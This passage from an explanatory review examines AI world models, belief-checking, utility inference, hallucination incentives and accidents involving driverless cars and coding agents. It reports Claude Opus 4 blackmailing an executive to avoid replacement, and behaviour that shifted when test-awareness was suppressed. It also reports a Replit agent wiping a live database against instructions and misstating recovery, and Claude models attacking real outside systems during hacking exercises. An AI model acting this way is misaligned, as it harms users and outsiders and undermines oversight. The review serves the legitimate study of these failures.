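| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 tokens. At a detour rate of 1%, about a third of such routes would include a detour, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make this model fail.

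Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they took routes from the true map and added errors at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a good map with occasional errors.

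Larger language models had similar trouble with a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the full arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged further clues differently depending on which set it had seen.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and could use these patterns to identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They could also read the exact set of legal turns from the patterns for 99.4% of intersections. They then edited the activations so that the model represented the taxi as being next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections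 they could test, the model's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial.

The map was good, but the model sometimes lost track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections as patterns in a small part of the network's activations, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection the strongest, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. This happened mainly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. In one common type of failure, removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 80%, and strengthening the signal reduced it by 56%.

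Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. When they kept the same pairs of routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 because the rest of the ride had become harder. The activations still indicated the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases.

So this model had the right ontology but sometimes had a mistaken belief about its state. Practising long rides might correct that better than more training on the street map. But Beckmann and colleagues based this diagnosis on the model that handled detours best. It may not apply to the model trained on shortest routes, which failed far more often and whose training covered far less of the city's variety. A good internal map also doesn't make the directions any safer for a passenger when the model is wrong about where it is.

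### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's method didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network would be more like Kepler's method or Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

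They then trained the network a little more, this time to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this quickly, but its predictions were poor.

In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each sample, and none was close to Newton's. One used only a single mass and did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

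Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could see:

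| Past positions visible | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short view of the past, the network resembled Newton, and with a long one it resembled Kepler. This shows that such networks can represent the force, but the task made that easy. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

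A network that sees only two positions has to work out little except the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also kept the strength of the sun's pull the same in every orbit, whereas the masses varied in the earlier study. They used linear probes, so they did not test whether the network would apply the force to a new problem.

The version that resembled Kepler made better long-range predictions. A designer who compared the two only by accuracy on ordinary orbits would choose it, and would discover what it lacked only when something unusual happened, such as a spacecraft firing its engine.

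### Situations that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested networks on Othello and on a corridor in which an agent can step left or right or stay put. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each state, trained the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different histories that led to the same state. In a corridor of five squares, the transformer, the type of network used in most language models, always predicted legal moves. But it scored 0.48 on the label test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

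The networks tended to treat two states alike when the same moves were legal in both. When the researchers trained Othello networks to draw the board, the drawing often contained errors, but the legal moves on the drawn board were still correct. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model had similar internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. This helped because a taxi that mistook one such intersection for another would usually still make a legal turn.

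Grouping situations this way could be harmful. A recycling robot can compact a pile of cloth whether or not there is a cat in it. If the robot is trained only to predict which actions are possible, its training does little to teach it the difference between the two piles. Language models can also learn the difference from human text, because people who find a cat in the laundry go on to write different things. The concern applies more to agents trained on machine logs, which may be identical for both piles.

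### Agents that predict the results of their actions

In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether a separate learned model could correct a language model's predictions. They describe each task as a set of interdependent steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The language model chooses an action and predicts how these statuses will change. A small network, trained on true records of the environment, makes its own prediction and estimates whether the action is valid and how risky it is. If the two predictions differ too much, the language model must revise its prediction or its action.

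The system measures agreement by dividing the number of steps that both models predict will change by the number that at least one of them predicts will change. If the language model predicts changes to steps A and B and the small network predicts changes to B and C, the agreement is 1/3. But the formula doesn't compare what the steps will change to, so if one model predicts that a repair will succeed and the other predicts that it will fail, they count as agreeing perfectly. The separate estimate of risk might still detect this disagreement.

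The main results look impressive:

| Planner | Tasks completed | Wrongly predicted statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Language agent that replans | 66.8% | 20.5% |
| Small network with a search procedure | 62.5% | 6.0% |
| Combination | 83.8% | 7.9% |

However, these figures come from a program that imitates the choices and mistakes of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The size of the improvement therefore depends partly on how well the program imitates a language model's response to corrections. In live runs with GPT-4o mini, the combination reduced the share of wrong predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens, but both planners succeeded in every completed run. In another live comparison, on one of the four benchmarks, the success rate rose from 75.5% to 79.5%.

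In another test, agents had to navigate a large database of linked facts. The language agent alone succeeded 83.3% of the time, even though 88.8% of the statuses it predicted were wrong. With the small network's help, it succeeded 87.2% of the time, and 79.7% of the predicted statuses were still wrong. Success at a task can therefore be very poor evidence that an agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, at least when the environment reports the real result after every step.

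The correction also covers only what the small network can represent. In these tasks the network predicts the status of each step, so an agent can learn from it that a step will fail, but not that completing the step will hurt someone.

### Agents that check what they believe

An agent's beliefs can also go out of date while it works. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), an agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is open. At each step, it can either act or check one belief. A check reveals the truth but uses up the step. The method, called ENVPROBE, decides what to check by adding four numbers between 0 and 1:

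priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + (1 − stated confidence).

Suppose the agent is about to walk through a door. The door might score 0.8 for importance, 1 for relevance and 0.5 for time since the last check. If the agent is 95% confident that the door is open, its uncertainty adds 0.05, for a total of 2.35. A lamp elsewhere might score 0.2, 0 and 0.9 on the same measures. If the agent is 60% confident about the lamp, its uncertainty adds 0.4, for a total of 1.5. The agent checks the door, although it is less sure about the lamp.

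Song and Cai tested GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds: one with tools that depended on one another, one with objects and locks, and one with a network of paths that could open or close. In the world of tools, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when it used ENVPROBE, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. ENVPROBE also kept the agent's accuracy in the world of tools above 60% for about 7.5 steps on average, compared with 1.7 for regular checks.

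These comparisons show that it matters which beliefs an agent checks, but not that checking is better than never checking, despite the abstract's claim of a substantial improvement. In one comparison in the spatial worlds, an agent that never checked ended with 38.7% of its beliefs correct, compared with 35.2% for an agent that checked whatever it was least sure about. Each check replaces an action from which the agent might also have learned something, and in a changing world its result may soon be out of date.

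In the spatial worlds, an agent's beliefs became unreliable an average of 2.4 steps before its actions did, so monitoring the beliefs would often have given some warning. In the world of tools, actions became unreliable first about half the time, because one wrong belief about a required tool can invalidate an action while most other beliefs are still correct.

### Values inferred from choices

Researchers can also test what a language model values by asking it to choose between two outcomes, with no option to decline. After many such choices, they look for a set of utilities that would explain them. A common assumption, much like the one Okcu and colleagues made about their grid agent, is

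P(choosing A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A))).

Suppose a model chooses to save a dog rather than a painting 88% of the time, and a painting rather than a chair 88% of the time. Each result implies a difference of about 2 in utility, so the dog's utility should be about 4 higher than the chair's, and the model should choose the dog over the chair 98% of the time. If the model prefers the chair, no set of utilities can explain all three results.

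In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues analysed models' choices across many scenarios. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, meaning that a single utility function fitted their choices better. They concluded that these models were developing value systems of their own, and that developers should study and control those values rather than only adjust behaviour.

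Critics reply that such preferences can shift with the wording or format of the questions. Suppose a model has no preference but picks the first option 88% of the time. If the dog is always listed first, the researcher will infer a utility difference of 2 that doesn't exist. Asking every question in both orders removes this error, but the answer can still depend on whether the same outcome is described as "a dog survives" or "a dog avoids death". A forced choice also doesn't let the model answer that it is indifferent.

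Coherence alone is weak evidence of a value. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would have coherent preferences, and a utility function would fit them exactly. Rewording the descriptions would expose this rule. A model might also consistently reproduce the priorities that people express in writing without using those priorities when it acts.

The coherence of these answers doesn't show that the inferred utilities predict what the model will do as an agent. To test this, researchers would have to infer the utilities from a set of questions, then use them unchanged to predict the agent's choices in tasks where the same outcomes are at stake. Okcu and colleagues ran a similar test with values inferred from an agent's moves. In new states, those values predicted fewer than half of its moves. Values inferred from answers would have to carry over to a situation that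 differs more, because the model would be acting rather than answering questions.

One reason they might not is that the question names everything at stake. A model asked to choose between a spoiled bale and a dead cat doesn't need to think of the cat on its own. The same model running a compactor may receive only a weight and a temperature. Even if its answers show that it values cats, it could still crush one because it never considered that a cat might be inside.

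### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this in two stages. In the first, training on text, a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will be led by statistical pressure to produce some of the false ones. For example, if a model has learned what birth dates look like but its training text never gave a particular person's, any date would be a plausible continuation.

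The second stage explains why the problem persists. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing scores better on average than not answering whenever p, the probability of being right, is above zero. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c).

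| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score of a 25% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.25 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.5 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −6.5 |

Suppose a model knows 60 of the 100 answers on a test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits that it doesn't know those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets an average of 10 more right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 if wrong answers carry no penalty and 40 if each one loses a point. A developer who compared a model that admits ignorance with one that guesses, using scores without a penalty, would pick the one that guesses.

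On this explanation, a model can hallucinate without having any false beliefs. Unlike the agent in *Epistemic Traps*, which misjudges which answers will win approval, it guesses because guessing is the best policy under ordinary grading. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards score answers. They argue that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough while the main benchmarks still penalised uncertainty.

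Partial credit for uncertainty can also fail to discourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of WildBench, a benchmark that grades answers to real users' questions on a 10-point scale. WildBench offers some credit for uncertainty, but its guidelines suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

Grading is probably not the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also discusses training on human judgments, which can reward agreement because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model could still avoid false claims by declining to answer, so the proof limits honesty less than it may seem to. But a model that declined too often would be useless, and a penalty of 9 would stop a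 model from giving a helpful answer it was 85% sure of.

### Confidence, abstention and questions

A penalty for wrong answers makes a model better at abstaining only if its confidence is a good guide to when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it will answer every time and average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per question, instead of the 0 it would get by abstaining.

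Some evidence suggests that models have usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. An agent has a harder task because it has to judge whether something it learned twenty steps ago is still true, without a list of possible answers.

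Song and Cai's results suggest that an agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which of its beliefs are wrong. In the world of tools, removing stated confidence from ENVPROBE's formula raised the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%. Removing importance to the task instead lowered the share to 27.1%, and removing relevance to the next action lowered it to 31.0%. The agent was better at finding its mistakes when it considered which beliefs its plan depended on than when it considered its stated confidence.

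They also prove that an agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts can never find the mistakes it is confident about. If it has ten wrong beliefs and is confident in seven of them, it can correct at most three, however many checks it makes. Researchers can measure the problem of a missing doubt here because they know the true state of the simulated world.

Removing stated confidence from the formula made the agent's beliefs more accurate, but it then completed 8.2% of its tasks, down from 20.5%. Song and Cai attribute the drop to the agent spending steps on checking instead of on the task. These figures are for GPT-4o mini, and more capable agents from 2026 may be better calibrated and waste fewer steps. The trade-off applies to any model, because a check that takes time is worthwhile only if it helps more than what the agent could have done instead.

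Asking a person for clarification involves the same trade-off. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old version of a report, and the agent is 80% sure which file that is. Deleting the right file is worth 10, deleting the wrong one costs 50, and a question costs 1:

Delete now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent should ask. But if a benchmark gives 1 point for deleting the right file without help and 0 for everything else, deleting without asking scores 0.8 on average and asking scores 0. An agent trained on this benchmark would learn not to ask, even if it was perfectly calibrated and preferred to know the answer. Its failure to ask would be poor evidence of overconfidence.

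### What behavioural tests miss

Like Nayebi's bets, behavioural tests cover only what someone thought to include, and finding rare failures takes many trials. If an agent passes 300 independent tests, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. An agent that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 uses. An agent that could tell a test from real use might also behave differently in each, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help with that.

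The taxi studies illustrate a different problem, since the same illegal turns could come from a bad map or from losing track of position on a good map. Researchers who can't look inside an agent can still separate some explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, an investigator could vary the price the recycling robot pays to check a pile. The robot with a complete model would pay up to 9.8. Above that price, leaving the pile alone is better. A robot that values animals but puts the risk at 0.05% would pay up to 0.5. Neither a robot that gives animals no value nor one without the concept of an animal would pay anything. If the investigator offered checks only at a price of 1, the last three robots would behave identically.

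The investigator could next tell the robot that there is a cat in the pile. If it stops, it must place some value on cats. But with a language-model agent, telling it about the cat both raises a possibility it may not have considered and removes any doubt about it. To find out which made the difference, the investigator could instead ask the agent what might be in the pile before it acts. If it mentions animals and compacts the pile anyway, it had the concept. If it mentions animals and stops, the question may have made it think of them.

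## Accidents in which a working system had the wrong model

After an accident, investigators can't change what the system was offered or told to see how it would respond, so they have to work from its records. Driverless cars keep unusually good records because they log what they detect, how they classify it and where they predict it will go. Investigators can compare this log with what was on the road.

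### Uber, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving system registered. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures.

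The system predicted where an object would go by using its earlier positions and, for most kinds of object, a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. But whenever the system changed an object's classification, it ignored the positions from before the change. If it classified something as "other", it gave the object no goal and treated it as stationary.

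| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
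| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so in effect it tracked a series of new objects, which it treated as standing still or about to travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

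The system had a category for pedestrians, so this was not simply a missing entity. The NTSB found that the design did not consider people who cross outside a crosswalk. It also reported that the system gave such pedestrians no goal but could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the middle of a road, and the system tried several wrong hypotheses about what she was without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

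The system also acted on its latest best guess without allowing for how uncertain that guess was. If an object's classification keeps changing between "vehicle" and "other" and then becomes "bicycle", the system has not recognised the object, and that alone is a reason to slow down. The car had time to do so. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. To stop short of Herzberg, it would have had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the system first detected her.

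The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake immediately. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't alert the operator during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The braking rule placed no value on making an unavoidable collision less severe, but that omission doesn't explain why the system failed to predict the collision earlier.

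The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The mistaken model started the sequence, but there were almost no safeguards left to stop it because Uber no longer used a second operator and had Volvo's own emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving.

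After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if this can only make a collision less severe. It also put a second operator back in its test cars and made Volvo's emergency braking available. Keeping the history improves the software's model of the road, while the other changes help when that model is wrong.

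### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator includes a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's separate timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the car's design.

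Unlike Uber's system, the Cruise car had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian. She crossed its lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The car predicted her path and the Nissan's and checked whether either would conflict with its own, but not whether the two would collide.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car stopped tracking her about a second after the first collision, although it recognised her intermittently until shortly before its own impact. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It began to steer and brake 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected something in the space ahead, not because it was still tracking a pedestrian. Koopman points out that it behaved as though it had forgotten a person whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

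The two analyses disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, but she had only just landed in its lane by then. It also estimated that a driver at night takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard and would have needed more than another second to stop, so a human would probably have hit her too. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because braking at that moment would have left about two seconds to spare. Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped, but to stop with a comfortable margin it would have needed to predict that a person hit in the next lane might land in its own.

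The car's front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. Depending on the kind of collision, its software could either keep it in place or pull it over to the outermost lane. The software's estimate of her position was wrong, so it registered a side impact, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it kept looking for a place to stop.

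The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. One wheel began to slip because her body was resisting the car's movement. The system treated the slip as a problem with the car's ability to drive and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

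The car's collision software had the relevant value, because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the trouble in recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference to what the car did after the impact. The car was wrong about where she was, and the harm came from acting on a single estimate of her position. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to waiting in the lane and 1,000 to dragging someone, the figures used for the recycling robot's check and a crushed animal. The car should then wait unless it is at least 99.9% sure that nobody is underneath. It had lost track of a pedestrian seconds earlier and then hit something, so that much confidence was hardly justified.

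Waiting would also have let Cruise's remote assistants check the scene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before it moved again. This safeguard would have worked even if the car were no better at locating a person underneath it.

Wang and colleagues trace accidents like these through the stages of a decision. In their hypothetical example, a robot's internal state loses an obstacle's location, so its model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path. The Cruise car's error also began with its estimate of the current situation. Uber's system located Herzberg but wrongly predicted where she would go. At a later stage, a system can choose the wrong action even after detecting the hazard.

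### Waymo, 2025 and 2026

Several recent defects in Waymo's driverless taxis arose at that later stage. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but then drove on too early, the company reported in December 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Some cars then inferred that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to let it pass. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

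The new method introduced an error into the cars' model of the world, but this led to a violation only because the software could rank getting out of the way above waiting for the bus. The feature that made cars give way to priority vehicles predated the new method, apparently without causing this behaviour. Waymo corrected the order of priorities, which should keep a car in place even when its model wrongly shows it blocking someone.

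The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) are preliminary, and the cause was still under investigation in March 2026.

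This car had the concept of a school bus, stopped for one, and checked before driving on, but it acted on a false answer. How far a car should trust such an answer depends on its prior belief. Suppose it is 90% sure the signals are on, and assistants answer wrongly 5% of the time. After a "no", the odds that the signals are on are 9 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.47. That is still a probability of 32%, so the car should keep waiting or ask someone else.

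On 20 April 2026, another Waymo car, with nobody inside, detected flood water on a 40 mph road. It registered that the water might be impassable, but slowed down and drove on. Waymo's account of the incident, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), does not explain why the car slowed down instead of stopping. The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was too deep, or given too little weight to the danger of losing control. As a temporary measure, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, which protects the cars whichever explanation is right.

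A third problem involved construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The cause could therefore be a wrong ranking of values, a failure to detect the construction zone, or both.

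Waymo's repair addressed all three possible defects. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. A company can make such a repair without knowing which defect caused each event, and it won't learn the cause from the repair working.

### Agents that deleted data

When a software agent deletes someone's files, there is usually no official investigation, and the best account often comes from the user. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts at the time, it then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him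 he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Like other stated beliefs, this explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Several explanations fit what the agent did. It may have taken the empty results to mean that there was nothing to lose, when it should have been unsure. It may not have represented that its command would affect live data. Or it may have represented this correctly but given too little weight to the data or to Lemkin's instruction. It could also have had the right beliefs and values but chosen an action that didn't follow from them, like the grid agent that walked into walls.

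The agent's access mattered more than any of these. It could change the live database while it was developing the application, and an instruction in the conversation did not stop it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. With separate databases, a mistaken command during development destroys only test data, whatever the agent believed when it ran the command.

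A second case from the same month points more clearly to an agent's failure to doubt its model. Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded. When someone tells Windows to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist, it may instead give the file the folder's name. The agent moved the files one after another, and each overwrote the one before.

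If Gupta's account is right, the agent had the concept of a folder and was trying to preserve the files. But it was wrong about one fact that every later command depended on, which it could have checked by listing the folder's contents. Here, too, a simple restriction would have limited the damage, because a tool that refuses to overwrite a file without confirmation would have stopped at the second file.

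### Rates and might-have-beens

Case reports can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. With one fatal crash in 50,000 trips, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 2 million to one in 9,000. This range probably overstates the risk on Uber's routes in general, because anyone who calculates it has chosen this route for its crash.

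It would be more useful to know how often the system failed when someone crossed in front of it away from a crosswalk. The NTSB obtained a count of 66 pedestrians in one day along the stretch of road near the crash, though a musical event may have raised the number. The count does not show how many of them crossed in front of Uber's cars, or how often the system lost someone's history without consequences, which can happen many times before anyone is hit.

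Earlier accidents would also have been a misleading guide. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone who looked only at these would have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. Cruise's record would have been misleading too, since its cars had driven more than five million miles before their first pedestrian injury.

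It is just as hard to know what a system would have done with a correct model. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber claimed that its revised software would have identified her and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Both estimates came from companies with an interest in the answer, and both concern a different system from the one that was driving.

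Correcting the model in Uber's original system might not have prevented the collision. If the system had recognised Herzberg and predicted her path only two seconds before impact, it could not have stopped in time within its braking limits. It would then probably have suppressed braking for a second, as it did with the wrong model. How much a correct belief helps depends on when the system forms it and how the rest of the design lets the system act on it.

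The Cruise crash is similarly hard to divide into separate causes. The car might not have dragged the woman if it had correctly identified the impact as frontal, if its map had been correct, or if a rule had made it wait for a remote assistant. Exponent declined to name a single root cause for the whole incident, and it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Its analysis can identify errors that contributed to the harm, but it can't show how the car would have behaved if only one of them had been corrected.

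Replaying a recording of the street with one error corrected would not settle this, because the people and vehicles around the car might behave differently if it braked earlier. Language-model agents are easier to rerun from the same starting point with one fact changed, as researchers did after the intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models in 2026.

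## The Claude intrusions of 2026 and the experiments that replayed them

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive over the affair in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that this was a test.

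The comparison can't show that the stated belief changed the behaviour, because the model itself sorted the runs into real situations and tests, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers intervened more directly in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns in the model's activations that were related to recognising a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on recognising that it is being tested. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended deeper investigation of this awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6.

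By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running simulations of this kind on models from six companies. It distinguished models that carry out harmful requests from models that act on their own motives. The models behind the intrusions that came to light that summer fit neither description well, because they were trying to complete legitimate exercises and harmed outsiders in the process.

The link between stated belief and harm was also reversed. Claude Opus 4 did more harm when it said the situation was real, whereas some of the models in the intrusions did harm while saying it was not. These findings are compatible because a model has a reason to behave well if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but no reason to spare targets it believes are simulated for a hacking exercise.

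### Four intrusions

All four intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The intrusions spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

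| Model | What it did | What it usually said about its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Entered an outsider's system after its own target became unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one and copied its users' data | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
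| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until near the end | It stopped of its own accord |

OpenAI's models made a similar mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they were also mistakenly connected to the internet, and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise.

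### Two accounts of the same events

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the intrusions, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It explained them mainly by a false belief. The prompts had ruled out internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself prove that something was wrong. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test).

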